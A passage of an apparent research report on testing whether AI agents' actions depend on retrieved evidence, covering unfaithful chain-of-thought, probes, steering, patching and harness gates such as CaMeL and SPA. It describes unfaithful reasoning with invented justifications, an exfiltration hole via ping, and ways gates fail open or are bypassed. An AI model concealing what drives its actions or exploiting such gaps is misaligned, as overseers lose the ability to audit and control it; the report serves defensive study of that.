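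They also found that a hint can influence an answer through reasoning that never mentions the hint. Similarly, the status "duplicate" might lead our agent to write "there was only one order, so one payment is enough". The record shaped that reasoning without being mentioned in it, and that reasoning might lead the agent to issue the refund.

Their other argument is less convincing. They generated many responses to each question and calculated how often at least one of *k* responses mentioned the hint. With a hint attributed to a Stanford professor, the figure for one model reached nearly 90% at *k* = 16. They take this as a sign that the hint was often missing only because a single explanation has to be selective. But if each response independently had just a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 would do so 89% of the time. An auditor checking C2's refund has only one explanation,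 which is no more complete because other runs might have produced a better one. Extra responses also made little difference when the hints were hidden in metadata or visual marks.

### From answering questions to using evidence

Most of these studies concern models answering questions without tools, often about things they learned in training. A model can ignore a false sentence about photosynthesis because it has already learned the right answer. A refund agent can't have learned the status of C2 in training, but it can still guess from the customer's complaint. The rates at which models ignored planted errors in science or mathematics are therefore weak evidence of how often a refund agent would ignore a lookup.

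What counts as a good result can also depend on the task. If an agent's answer to a mathematics problem follows its written steps, that usually indicates that the steps explain the answer. When an agent is deciding on a refund, we'd want it to abandon a false sentence in its reasoning as soon as the sentence conflicts with the record. A low score on a text-editing test could therefore come from an agent that checks its evidence carefully or from one that always issues refunds. Editing the text alone can't distinguish the two, so the table at the start of this section also varies the record.

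Li, Krishnan and Padman found that a system can have the facts right and still choose the wrong action, so an agent that writes "not a duplicate" may still issue the refund.

A shop could fill in all four rows of the table for its own agent. Twenty runs per row, or 80 in total, would be enough to recognize effects as large as the invented ones. But the edited reasoning has to appear as the agent's own, and many companies that host models don't allow this. Han and colleagues found that some hosted models have integrity checks that interfere with editing their reasoning. When the researchers put the flawed argument in the conversation instead, the models often treated it as the user's. Some providers also show customers only a summary of the reasoning, so customers may not have the original text to edit.

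The shop can test whether the refund depends on the record by re-running the agent with the status changed, without using the agent's reasoning. The reasoning is still useful for deciding what else to change. If the agent keeps mentioning that the customer has shopped there for nine years, the shop can remove that detail from the prompt and see whether the refund rate falls.

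## What the model's internal activity can show

An agent that writes "the record shows a duplicate, so I will refund it" may have decided on the refund before it wrote anything. Researchers look for such a decision in the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute. A model has dozens of layers, and each produces a list of several thousand numbers for every position in the text. The last position in the prompt is especially relevant because the model produces its first word of output from there.

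### Probes, steering and patching

A *probe* is a simple classifier that learns to read a fact or a decision from activations. A common form is

P(refund) = σ(w · x + b)

where x is the list of activations at one layer and position, w and b are weights fitted to past runs, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. Researchers often score probes by AUROC, which is the chance that the probe gives a higher number to a random run with a refund than to a random run without one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

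A high probe score shows that the activations contain information correlated with refunds, but the model may not use that information. If angry customers get more refunds, a probe could score well by detecting anger.

*Steering* tests whether a pattern in the activations affects what the model does. We average the activations over runs with a refund (μ₊) and over runs without one (μ₋), and add the difference while the model is running:

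h′ = h + α(μ₊ − μ₋)

Here h is the original list of activations and α sets the strength of the push. If the push changes the refund rate and an equally large push in an unrelated direction doesn't, the pattern affects the decision. But the push may produce activations that no real record would, so this result doesn't show that C2's record normally affects the decision through this pattern.

*Activation patching* instead copies activations from a real run into another run. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane used it to change written steps. We could also copy activations from a run in which C2's status is "not a duplicate" into a run in which it is "duplicate". If the agent then issues fewer refunds, the copied activations contain something that the refund depends on.

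### Decisions that probes can read before the reasoning

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would call a tool. They used two small reasoning models with public weights, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, and two benchmarks. In each case, the model received a request and a list of tools and had to decide whether to call one.

At the last position before the reasoning began, the best probes had an AUROC above 0.9 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. Their accuracy dropped about 5% of the way into the reasoning and then recovered to near-perfect by the end. The decision decoded before the reasoning matched the one decoded at the end more than 80% of the time.

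The researchers then steered the models towards or away from calling a tool, using 100 new examples for each test. The table shows how often the decision flipped at the strongest setting, in percentages:

| Model | Benchmark | Stopped calling a tool | Started calling a tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49 | 62 |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26 | 53 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11 | 21 |
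| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58 | 79 |

Esakkiraja and colleagues give the range as 7% to 79%, depending on the model and benchmark. Steering with a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no decisions.

When steering changed the decision, the written reasoning often contained a made-up justification. In one example, a user asks to hear the song "Baby Shark", but the only tool sets the volume. Normally the model explains that it can't play music. Under steering, it reasons that the user must want the volume tool and sets the volume to 100. Two AI judges classified the 62 cases in which Qwen3-4B started calling a tool on When2Call, and they agreed on 58. In 53 of those, the reasoning included invented facts, settings or user wishes.

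These results don't show that the models had fixed their decisions before reasoning. The researchers calculated the steering direction from activations at that early point, but they kept adding it while the model wrote, so it could have influenced the reasoning or the final choice directly. The reasoning also seems to have affected the decisions, because steering worked less well without it. The strongest steering made Qwen3-4B start calling a tool in 62% of the When2Call cases with reasoning on, but in only 29% with it off.

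The decision in this study also came before any evidence, just as the refund agent must decide whether to look up C2's record before it can know the status. An agent could decide to do the lookup before it reasons and still let the result determine the refund.

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked for models' answers to yes-or-no questions before the models wrote any reasoning. They tested five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, none trained as reasoning models. The models judged whether a statement contained an anachronism, whether a conclusion followed from its premises, whether a social interaction was acceptable, and whether a sentence about sports was plausible. The researchers applied probes to the activations just after the prompt's final words, "Let's think step by step:".

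The probes scored at least 0.988 on anachronisms and social judgments, and between 0.81 and 0.96 on sports. They scored only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, the task where written reasoning helped most. For example, it raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6%. The models seem to have worked out many of the logical deduction answers while writing.

Steering along the probe's direction always flipped more answers than an equally strong push in a random direction at right angles to it. Random pushes also flipped some answers, often levelling off near 50%, as we would expect from a model so disrupted that it was guessing. Some of the steered reasoning contained false premises, such as "Lionel Messi is a basketball player", and some drew the wrong conclusion from true premises. Cox and colleagues acknowledge that their steering also acted on the words of the final answer, so part of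 its effect may have bypassed any early decision. When they tried the same methods on one reasoning model, the probes had some success but steering rarely changed the answer.

A model can still change an answer that a probe can read early. On the anachronism task, written reasoning made little difference to most models' accuracy, and the probes were almost perfect. Yet when the researchers replaced a model's reasoning with a misleading argument, every model changed its answer more than half the time. So even if the refund agent leaned strongly towards a refund early on, the record might still be able to prevent it.

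Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, tried to read decisions with an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Jo asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. In 194 of 210 runs it recommended walking, which would leave the car behind. Just before the recommendation, the oracle answered "walk" in 15 of the 22 runs that Jo examined (68%), compared with 17% of the time on unrelated text. But it also answered "walk" in five of the six runs in which the model went on to recommend driving. Either the model's decision changed very late or the oracle was wrong about those runs. The oracle was also sensitive to wording: when the recommendation was already in the text, the oracle identified it in 2 of 16 runs if asked what answer the model would give, and in 11 of 16 if asked whether the model would say walk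 or drive.

### A decision that forms during the reasoning

*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) found that a model's decision to speak or stay silent was barely readable in advance. The model, Qwen3-8B, followed a conversation between several people and had to make this decision at each point. Speaking was the right choice about 13% of the time.

Before the reasoning began, a probe predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.664. A classifier given only the conversation text scored 0.631, so the activations added very little. After the reasoning, the probe scored 0.976, but Mendi and Bent caution that a probe at that point may partly be picking up on the explanation the model has just written. They also trained a version of the model to give its decision without reasoning first, and a probe on that version scored 0.997 at the end of the prompt.

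They also tested whether the reasoning affected the decision. Cutting the reasoning short changed many decisions, but replacing the missing part with neutral filler of the same length changed even more, so much of the apparent effect came from disrupting the format. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning still moved decisions back towards the original ones, so its content had a modest effect.

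Esakkiraja and colleagues may have been able to read decisions so much earlier because their model had less to work out. The model family is an unlikely explanation, since both studies used Qwen3 models. Whether a volume control can play a song is obvious from the prompt, but Qwen3-8B couldn't judge when to speak with reasoning turned off. It spoke at 98.9% of the points where it should have stayed silent. If a model can't make a sensible decision at the end of the prompt, there may be no decision there for a probe to find. The weak results of early probes for logical deduction fit this explanation.

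Training probably matters too. On the same task, the version of Qwen3-8B that learned to decide immediately had a readable decision at the same point where the ordinary version had almost none.

Some of the gap may come from how the researchers tested their probes. Esakkiraja and colleagues built their BFCL benchmark by combining a set of questions where a tool fits with a set where none does. A probe that only detected which set a question came from would predict most of the tool calls. Their main results include no comparison with a classifier that uses only the text. Mendi and Bent warn about such mixed test sets, and they chose the layer to probe without using the test data. The steering results suggest that the tool-call probes detected more than a difference between question sets, but the probes' scores may still be too high.

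Chance also limits early prediction. If an agent issues a refund in half of its runs from exactly the same prompt, no probe can predict those decisions from the prompt's activations, because the activations are the same in every run.

Checking one status field is easy, so a refund decision may well be readable from the model's internal activity as soon as the record arrives, before the agent reasons about it. The decision could still depend completely on the record, since the model would already have processed the status by then.

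### Readable information that does not drive the action

A model's activations can contain the right information even when its answers are wrong. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 2 9B a task that requires tracking nested brackets. A probe recovered the nesting depth with 82% accuracy, yet the model got every answer wrong. The model may have been unable to turn the depth into an answer, or the probe may have extracted the depth from activations that the model used for something else.

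*Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* (Sun and Kazakov, 2026) describes the probe that comes closest to detecting dependence itself. Sun and Kazakov ran Qwen3-32B as a customer-service agent in a simulated shop and trained a probe to predict, for any two tool calls, whether the earlier call's output had supplied a value to the later one. The probe had an AUROC of 0.869. A classifier that used only the order of the calls scored 0.792, and one that also used the tools' names and overlapping text scored 0.830, so most of the probe's performance could be achieved without looking inside the model.

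Sun and Kazakov then patched activations at the earlier call. This slightly changed the probe's output at the later call but never changed which call the agent made. The same happened with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Sun and Kazakov conclude that information about the dependency moves through the network, but they don't claim that it controls behaviour.

We also couldn't use their probe to answer our question about the refund. The researchers counted a call as linked to an earlier one if its arguments contained text copied from the earlier call's output. An identifier copied from C2's record would count as a link, but a refund that the agent issued because the status was "duplicate" would not, since the status doesn't appear in the request.

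Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, compared overlap in activations with causal effect more directly. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks activations into separate features, to find features that were active both when a model answered directly and when it answered after reasoning. They then removed the shared features and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. Overall, cases with above-average overlap were only 8% more likely than others to show an above-average effect. A reviewer who found the same features in a refund agent's reasoning and in its decision would still have to remove them to learn whether they affected the decision.

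### Beliefs, values and moves

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate what an agent believes from what it wants and what it does. The agent, gpt-oss-20b, moved around a small grid where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. The prompt showed the whole grid at every step, so the researchers could work out exactly what the agent should believe and which moves were best.

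They estimated beliefs by training probes to read the agent's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. Separately, they asked the model questions about the grid. To estimate values, they used *inverse reinforcement learning*, which starts from the agent's choices and looks for a score for each situation that would make those choices likely:

P(move) ∝ exp(value of the situation that the move leads to)

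The *belief-action gap* is the expected value of the agent's best move minus the expected value of the move it made, both calculated from its estimated beliefs. Suppose a refund agent's activations indicate a 90% chance that C2 is not a duplicate, and that a correct refund is worth 1 to the agent, a wrong one −1, and no refund 0. Issuing the refund has an expected value of 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. The best move is to make no refund, which is worth 0, so an agent that issues the refund has a gap of 0.8.

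Across 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the researchers forced the agent to move without reasoning and 0.268 after it had reasoned. The agent's moves became more consistent with its estimated beliefs after reasoning, even though the probes read those beliefs less accurately. In situations outside their training data, the probes identified the exact position 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after.

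These gaps depend on a rough estimate of what the agent valued. The estimated values correctly predicted 29.2% of new moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for guessing among the four possible moves. The researchers fitted the values separately for the two conditions, and the gap may have shrunk partly because the second fit was better.

To find out when the agent settled on a move, they cut its reasoning off at many points and made it choose a move at each one. They defined commitment as the earliest point after which its preferred move never changed. The median commitment point was 49% of the way through the reasoning, and the agent had changed its preference six times on average by then. When the agent also explicitly committed to a move in the text, its preference had nearly always settled before that statement, typically 523 tokens earlier.

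Changes of preference rarely came from correcting a mistaken belief. The researchers asked the agent six questions about its situation around each of 682 changes, and an answer went from right to wrong or from wrong to right in only 14 cases. In three other examples, the agent correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it.

Changing the written reasoning had a strong effect. The researchers combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another that had ended in a different move. On average, the agent gave the move that matched the transplanted reasoning a probability of about 60% to 67%, and the move it had originally made from that prompt only 13% to 17%. Adding a single sentence that recommended the agent's second choice often changed its preference. This always worked when the agent had given its eventual move a probability below 70%, and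 it worked 62.5% of the time when that probability was 95% or more.

Editing the activations had much less effect. The researchers edited the last 12 tokens of the reasoning, where activations strongly predicted how settled the agent was. Steering the activations there produced the intended move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random push of equal size. At the best layer, replacing all the activations for those tokens with ones from another decision produced that decision's move in 20.8% of cases.

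Okcu and colleagues claim only that the edits they tried did not reliably control the action. The activations still matter, because every output of the model comes from them. The readout at those tokens predicted how firmly the agent preferred a move, but editing the activations there may be a poor way to change which move it prefers. The edits also left the earlier reasoning in place, so the model could still draw on hundreds of words that favoured its original move.

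Patching can have a large effect in the right place. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) compared requests to carry out a task with requests to analyse it. Copying one layer's activations at the last position of the prompt from the first kind of request into the second made the model start a tool call on every held-out analysis request. The model produces its first word from that position, so a strong effect there is unsurprising. However, the experiment changed the wording of the request rather than any evidence, so it did not test whether the tool call depended on evidence.

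### Patching in a contradicted record

An experiment that used these methods to test C2's refund could go like this:

1. Train a probe to predict refunds, using practice cases in which the status is set at random so that nothing else about a case reveals it.
2. Run the agent up to the lookup and read the probe just before the record arrives.
3. Deliver the record and read the probe again before the agent writes anything.
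4. Repeat step 3 from the same saved state with a status that contradicts the refund.
5. Go back to the run with the original record, replace the activations at the status field with those from the contradicted run, and let the agent continue.

The table shows invented readings for the three refund agents from the start of the report, assuming that the probe predicts their behaviour perfectly:

| Agent | Before the record | After "duplicate" | After "not a duplicate" |
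| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Barely reacts to the record | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Refunds unless the status is negative | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| Refunds only if the status is positive | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.02 |

Readings before and after the actual record can't distinguish the top two agents. As with refund rates, that takes the contradicted record.

Even a large change in the probe's reading wouldn't prove that the refund depends on whatever the probe reads, which is why the last step patches the activations and measures refunds. We can express the result as the fraction of the effect that patching recovers:

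recovered fraction = (patched − original) / (contradicted − original)

Suppose the agent issues a refund in 95% of runs with the original record, 2% with the contradicted one, and 20% after patching. The recovered fraction is (20 − 95)/(2 − 95), or about 0.81, so most of the effect passes through the activations we copied. If the record had affected the refund only through its length, patching the status field alone would have recovered almost none of the effect.

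For the agent that barely reacts to the record, the denominator is only −5 points, so small random variation in the refund rates could make the result meaningless. We therefore have to re-run the agent with a changed record to establish that its action depends on the record before we can use patching to study how. The two versions of the record should also have the same number of tokens, so that each activation in one run has a counterpart in the other run.

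No published study appears to have run this whole experiment on an agent. The closest is *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026), which tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B in a small simulated file system. The agent had to archive every unlocked log file and leave locked files alone. Its first observation listed which files were locked. Later messages indicated that a file's lock had been switched, but not whether the file was now locked or unlocked.

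The researchers made pairs of histories that differed only in whether the first observation listed one file as locked. Nothing later in these histories mentioned that file's lock. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the file in 18 of 114 pairs when it was unlocked and in 4 when it was locked, so the action's dependence on the lock was about 12 percentage points. With reasoning, it moved the file in 45 pairs when it was unlocked and never when it was locked, so the dependence was about 39 points. Qwen3.5-9B's dependence rose from about 21 points without reasoning to 39 with it.

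They then used patching to trace the effect in the agents that didn't reason. They copied activations from the history with the locked file into the one with the unlocked file and measured how likely the model was to request the move. Copying activations across much of the history at a single layer recovered up to 57% of the difference for Qwen3-8B and 39% for Qwen3.5-9B.

This experiment patched evidence that contradicts an action into a run where the action was allowed. But it measured the probability of one command without reasoning, and the researchers did not read the agent's decision before and after the lock information arrived.

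Their other results show why a tester would have to apply the patch before the agent reasons. When they gave Qwen3-8B a history in which the file was locked, along with reasoning it had written for the unlocked version, it moved the file in 43 pairs, almost as many as when the file was unlocked. With the reasoning held fixed, changing the lock in the history affected the move in at most two pairs. The evidence affected the action almost entirely through the written reasoning, so a tester who kept the agent's earlier reasoning could miss the record's influence, as with leave-one-out scoring.

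Mouseli and Moayedi also asked the models directly whether files were locked. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B answered almost perfectly for files whose locks hadn't switched since they were last listed. Yet of its 112 attempts to move or delete a locked log file, 106 involved a file that was last listed as locked and hadn't switched since. Patching showed that the answer about the lock and the choice of action relied on activations at different positions. So asking a refund agent for C2's status would be a poor test of whether the status influenced its refund.

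An action can also depend strongly on the wrong fact. In some pairs, the lock had switched once, so the setting in the first observation was out of date. Where Qwen3-8B still acted on the old setting, patching recovered 81% of the difference in its action. A refund agent could likewise depend strongly on a status that the shop has since corrected.

### Correlates, cost and access

A probe can pick up anything that tends to accompany a decision. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (Mehta and Datta, 2026) measured how similar a model's activations were across repeated runs at the same step, as a sign that its behaviour had settled. Much of the association the paper found came from the runs having gathered the same evidence, and on one benchmark the association disappeared for hard questions. A probe trained on ordinary refund cases might likewise pick up the customer's complaint instead of the status,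 so the practice cases need a random status. Comparing the probe with a classifier that reads only the text shows how much the activations add.

Patching also takes a lot of computation. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) explains that each combination of layer and position requires another pass through the network. A record of 500 tokens in a model with 36 layers would need 18,000 passes, even if the tester measured only the probability of the next word. Letting the agent finish its task many times after each patch would take far more computation. Researchers usually patch several positions together to reduce the number of passes, which makes the result less precise.

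Most of these studies used models with fewer than 21 billion parameters, and even the 70-billion-parameter Llama model is well behind current systems. Larger models may store decisions differently, or the same edits may have less effect on them. Among the models that Cox and colleagues steered, the larger ones were less affected by random pushes, but the largest had only 9 billion parameters.

The main obstacle for most companies is access. Probes require the model's activations, and steering and patching also require control over the computation. Companies that host models generally don't give customers either one. Developers can examine their own models, as Anthropic did with activation oracles and other methods when it assessed the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6. A shop whose refund agent runs on a hosted Claude model can't examine C2's refund this way.

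## Making the action depend on the check by design

If a shop can't find out whether the model used C2's record, it can move the decision out of the model. The harness can hold back a refund until its own log shows that the required check returned the required result. The model still requests refunds, but an ordinary program that anyone can read controls which ones are sent.

### A refund rule in the harness

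Engineers call such a program a *gate*. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, define one as a fixed rule that takes the tool's name, its arguments and the state of the database, and returns "allow" or "reject". It makes no calls to a language model and changes nothing itself. For the duplicate-charge refund, a gate that reads the harness's log could be this short:

```
when the model requests refund(charge, amount):
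    result = latest logged output of lookup(charge)
    if result is missing or out of date:   block
    if result.status is not "duplicate":   block
    if amount is not result.amount:        block
    otherwise:                             send the refund
```

The harness writes the log, so the model can't open the gate just by writing that it saw "duplicate". The rule also searches the log for the charge named in the request, so a record for C1 won't allow a refund of C2.

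We can now work out part of the dependence formula by reading the code. For any record *e′* whose status isn't "duplicate", P(refund | h, e′) = 0, whatever the model does. The table applies this to the three invented refund agents, each of which requests a refund in 95 of 100 runs when the status is "duplicate":

| Agent | Requests when "not a duplicate" | Refunds sent when "not a duplicate" | Dependence without the gate | Dependence with the gate |
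| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Barely reacts to the record | 90 | 0 | 5 points | 95 points |
| Refunds unless the status is negative | 2 | 0 | 93 points | 95 points |
| Refunds only if the status is positive | 2 | 0 | 93 points | 95 points |

The gate also shows that each individual refund depended on the status. Re-running the agent that barely reacts could show only that between 5% and 11% of its refunds did. With the gate, all of them do, because it would have blocked the same request if the status had been different. This is true even when the shop's order log agrees with the payment record, because the log can't replace that record under this rule.

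The 95 points describe the model and the harness together. The first agent's requests still depend on the status by only 5 points.

### Ways around the gate

Many harnesses already have a place for such a rule. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) lists Claude Code, Cursor, LangChain and CrewAI among the products that can run a program before each tool call and wait for its decision. Because the program runs outside the model, an attacker who persuades the model to request a refund still hasn't got past the check.

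The guarantee fails if the agent can send money some other way. Every request must go through the check, a principle security engineers call *complete mediation*. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how Claude Code once asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data out, but mistakenly let `ping` run without it. An attacker could leak passwords by having `ping` contact a website whose name contained them. A refund gate would have a similar hole if the agent also had a tool for adjusting customers' balances.

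The gate must also block the refund if an error occurs. Reddy and colleagues' gates allow the call if the gate crashes, so that a bug doesn't block legitimate work. If a refund gate did the same, a malformed record could crash it and the refund would go through.

Some gates enforce only the order of steps. *HASTE* (2026), a method for adapting harnesses to new attacks, produced one that blocks any action with side effects unless the agent has read something first. The gate also blocks a read and a write that the model requests together, so the model can't write a refund request before the lookup result exists. But an agent that barely reacts to the lookup result would still pass, because the gate doesn't check what the lookup returned.

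A condition can also be true because there was nothing to check. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a catalogue of 69 agent loops and the gates that control them, warns that a test suite can pass when it runs on an empty collection. Suppose the refund rule requires all matching records to have the status "duplicate". If the search finds no records, most programming languages treat that condition as true, and the harness would send the refund.

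### Turning a written policy into gates

Gates can improve an agent's results as well as its safety. Reddy and colleagues tested four of them on 50 simulated airline tasks in which the tools carry out forbidden changes without reporting an error. GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a second set of runs gave almost the same gain. Nearly all of it came from one gate, which checks whether the airline's policy allows a cancellation and was right all 161 times it blocked a call. Another gate was right only 5% of the time. An agent can still fail after a correct block. On the 26 tasks where a gate blocked something, agents succeeded 33.1% of the time with gates, compared with 13.8% without them.

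A language model can't yet write the rules reliably on its own. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) used one to turn written policies into gates, then used ordinary software to check each rule against the tool descriptions. The model turned the instruction to authenticate the user before any action into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated. The rule also blocked the two lookup tools that do the authenticating, so no conversation could get past it. The software repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate rules for the airline and 13% of those for a shop.

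Other rules look sound but work badly. During development, one blocked 95.9% of the calls it governed in runs that had completed their tasks correctly. Yu and colleagues found this by replaying the rules over recorded traces from an agent without gates. This test needs no new runs and would also make sense for a refund gate.

With the final rules in place, the share of data-changing calls that violated airline policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%. The gates did this mostly by removing bad calls. In the published counts, violations fell from 234 to 3, while calls that followed the policy fell from 119 to 113.

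### Judging a source useless and still using it

An easier alternative is to tell the model the rule and trust it to comply. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches in a setting where both an agent's judgment of its evidence and its next action could be measured.

Their agents answered questions by searching a collection of ten paragraphs, with at most eight actions per question. The researchers made the search tool fail by replacing its results with paragraphs from other questions. In some runs the tool failed throughout, in others it recovered after one to three results, and in others it began failing only at the third result. An agent would therefore do badly if it always gave up early or never gave up.

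After each result, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the copy whether the last result was useful or useless. The agent never saw this exchange. The models whose judgments they recorded called a failing source's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Most also recognized a relevant paragraph as useful at least 77% of the time when they first retrieved it, so they weren't calling everything useless.

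But the agents rarely acted on these judgments. After judging five results in a row useless, Qwen3-8B stopped searching and answered on only 1 of 292 questions, Qwen3-32B on 19 of 284, and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1 of 284. When the harness forced Haiku to answer at that point, it got 114 of the 284 questions right, so it was losing correct answers by continuing to search.

It is surprisingly hard to tell whether an agent's stopping depends on evidence. We might check whether it stops more often after five useless results than after two. But if the tool fails from the start, the fifth useless result also comes later than the second, so an agent that always stops at the sixth action would seem to respond to the evidence. The researchers therefore compare different histories at the same step:

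Δ = P(answer | every result so far judged useless) − P(answer | latest result judged useless, an earlier one judged useful)

They call this the *time-matched contrast*. Suppose an agent has just received its fifth result. If it always answers at this point, both probabilities are 1 and Δ is 0. If it answers only after five useless results, the first probability is 1, the second is 0, and Δ is 1. A negative Δ means the agent answers more often when it has found something useful, which may be reasonable.

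The published figures average this over decisions made after three to six results. An agent that follows the five-in-a-row rule perfectly does nothing different after three or four results, so its average is well below 1 (0.38 in the researchers' simulations). The measure can also miss an agent's response to results entirely. It gave 0 for a simulated agent that waited for seven useless results.

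The table shows Δ for the four models with public weights. "Rule stated" means that the prompt told the agent to answer from its own knowledge after five useless results in a row. "Rule enforced" means that the harness left it no other action at that point:

| Model | Basic prompt | Budget stated | Cost per search stated | Rule stated | Rule enforced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.11 | −0.18 | −0.18 | −0.31 | +0.33 |
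| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.02 | −0.10 | −0.17 | +0.09 | +0.37 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.06 | −0.20 | −0.19 | −0.18 | +0.33 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.07 | 0.00 | +0.09 | +0.08 | +0.33 |

Stating the rule worked only partly for two of the models and not at all for the others. Δ was still between −0.24 and −0.14 when the three smaller models were shown a running count of their useless judgments and asked to weigh continuing against answering.

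Telling the smaller models about the eight-action limit made them answer, but mostly on the last action. When the researchers doubled the limit, these models typically answered on the sixteenth action instead of the eighth. The stopping point did not change under the enforced rule.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the enforced rule produces a positive Δ by construction, but they could not assume it would improve success. Averaged over the patterns of failure, it raised success by 3 to 6 percentage points for the four models in the table and by about 10 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Stating the budget did as well or better for some models, so success rates alone wouldn't have shown which agents were responding to evidence. The results held up on 300 new questions, where the enforced rule gave a Δ of 0.30 to 0.35.

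Claude Sonnet 5 was the only agent tested without extra help whose stopping depended even partly on the evidence. It still searched until its budget ran out on 29 of the 65 questions where the rule would have stopped it.

A refund gate would need to differ from this rule in three ways. The rule relies on the model's judgment of each result, which did about as well as a crude program that counted words shared with the question, whereas a gate can read the status field directly. The harness also enforced the rule by telling the model that searching was unavailable. In a related test, models followed the same instruction at 89% to 98% of decision points, so a gate shouldn't depend on the model following instructions. Finally, the rule makes the agent answer from memory, which is a sensible last resort for a trivia question, but a refund agent should pass the case to a person after five failed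 lookups.

A fixed threshold can also be wrong. In a test where the source recovered only after five failures, the rule lowered Qwen3-8B's success on those questions by about 21 percentage points because it ended the attempts shortly before the source recovered.

### Plans written before the results arrive

A gate controls one action at a time, whereas *plan-first* systems have the model write out the whole task as a program before it sees any tool results. Ordinary software then runs the program. One of the best known is CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025). According to *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026), one model turns the user's request into code and never sees the data that the code retrieves. A second model reads the retrieved text and extracts what the code needs, but can't change the code. CaMeL also records where each value came from and who may receive it, and checks these records before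 each tool call.

Girrens and Wang's own system, SPA, uses a much smaller language with only six kinds of step. Two of them are conditions and loops. A plan for C2 might look like this:

```
record = get_charge("C2")
condition: record.status equals "duplicate"
    if true:   refund("C2", 49.99)
    if false:  display "This charge is not a duplicate."
```

The model writes the plan in one attempt before the lookup and isn't involved afterward, so it can't revise the plan after seeing results. We can therefore tell exactly what would have happened in this run if the status had been different.

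Taint labels also become more informative. In SPA, the label on a step is

label(step) = label(conditions the step is under) ⊔ label(inputs to the step)

The labels therefore follow implicit flows. In the plan above, the refund request gets the record's label because it is inside a condition that reads the status. FIDES would label the refund too, but only because it labels everything after the lookup. If SPA's plan also looked up a parcel to tell the customer where it was, the refund wouldn't carry the parcel's label.

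However, the label doesn't show what the condition tests. SPA's language includes a test for whether a value exists. If the plan issued the refund whenever the record had any status, the request would have the same label, and customers with the status "not a duplicate" would get refunds. Someone has to read the plan to find this mistake.

The model that writes the plan may also leave the condition out. SPA checks that a plan is well formed and that its information flows follow the security policy, but it doesn't enforce the shop's requirement of a status check before a refund. The shop could add that requirement by having the harness reject any plan that issues a refund without the right condition. Once the harness accepts a plan, the refund's dependence on the status check no longer relies on the model.

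This breaks down when the evidence is a paragraph of text instead of a status field. SPA would have its second model read the paragraph and answer in a fixed format, and the condition would test that answer. The refund would depend on the answer, but we couldn't tell from the plan whether the answer depended on the paragraph. If the model always replied "duplicate", the refund decision would be the same whatever the paragraph contained.

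### Results the model cannot see

A less drastic design lets the model keep choosing one step at a time but hides the tool results from it. Costa and colleagues call this *variable passing*. When a tool returns an email, the harness stores the text and gives the model only a name for it, such as `#read_emails_0`. The model can ask the harness to send `#read_emails_0` to someone, and the harness substitutes the text just before sending.

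If the status is hidden from the model and the harness blocks refunds when it is negative, any dependence on the status must come from that rule. This makes the dependence easy to audit, but the model can't notice anything the rule doesn't cover, such as a note that the customer has already received the money another way.

Many tasks don't fit these designs. If a user asks an agent to complete everything due today on a to-do list, nobody can write the steps before reading the list. A refund that depends on a single status field is easier, because the plan can include a branch for each outcome.

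These designs can lower task completion. In Costa and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo, hiding all untrusted data from GPT-4o, with no way for it to inspect that data, lowered its completion rate from 98.8% to 57.4% on the banking tasks and from 93.3% to 38.1% on the Slack tasks, even with no security policy in force. Yu and colleagues report that CaMeL lowered task completion from 84% to 77% in its main configuration, and by 3 to 32 percentage points across six configurations.

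Labels reduced SPA's completion rate on AgentDojo tasks more, from 53.0% to 29.0%. With labels on, SPA rejected about 53% of plans, usually because a plan used untrusted data in an action that required trusted data. A shop using SPA would therefore have to declare its payment records trusted before it could issue any conditional refund. Girrens and Wang suggest that future systems could raise the trust level of a value after an explicit check.

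### When the check is wrong

A gate shows that the harness wouldn't have sent the refund without a particular logged result. The model may still have ignored that result, and the gate's log can help reveal this. If the harness blocks 90 refund requests for every 100 customers whose status is "not a duplicate", the model is making little use of the status. These counts aren't controlled comparisons, but they take no extra work to collect. A shop should look at them before it gives the same model a task without a gate.

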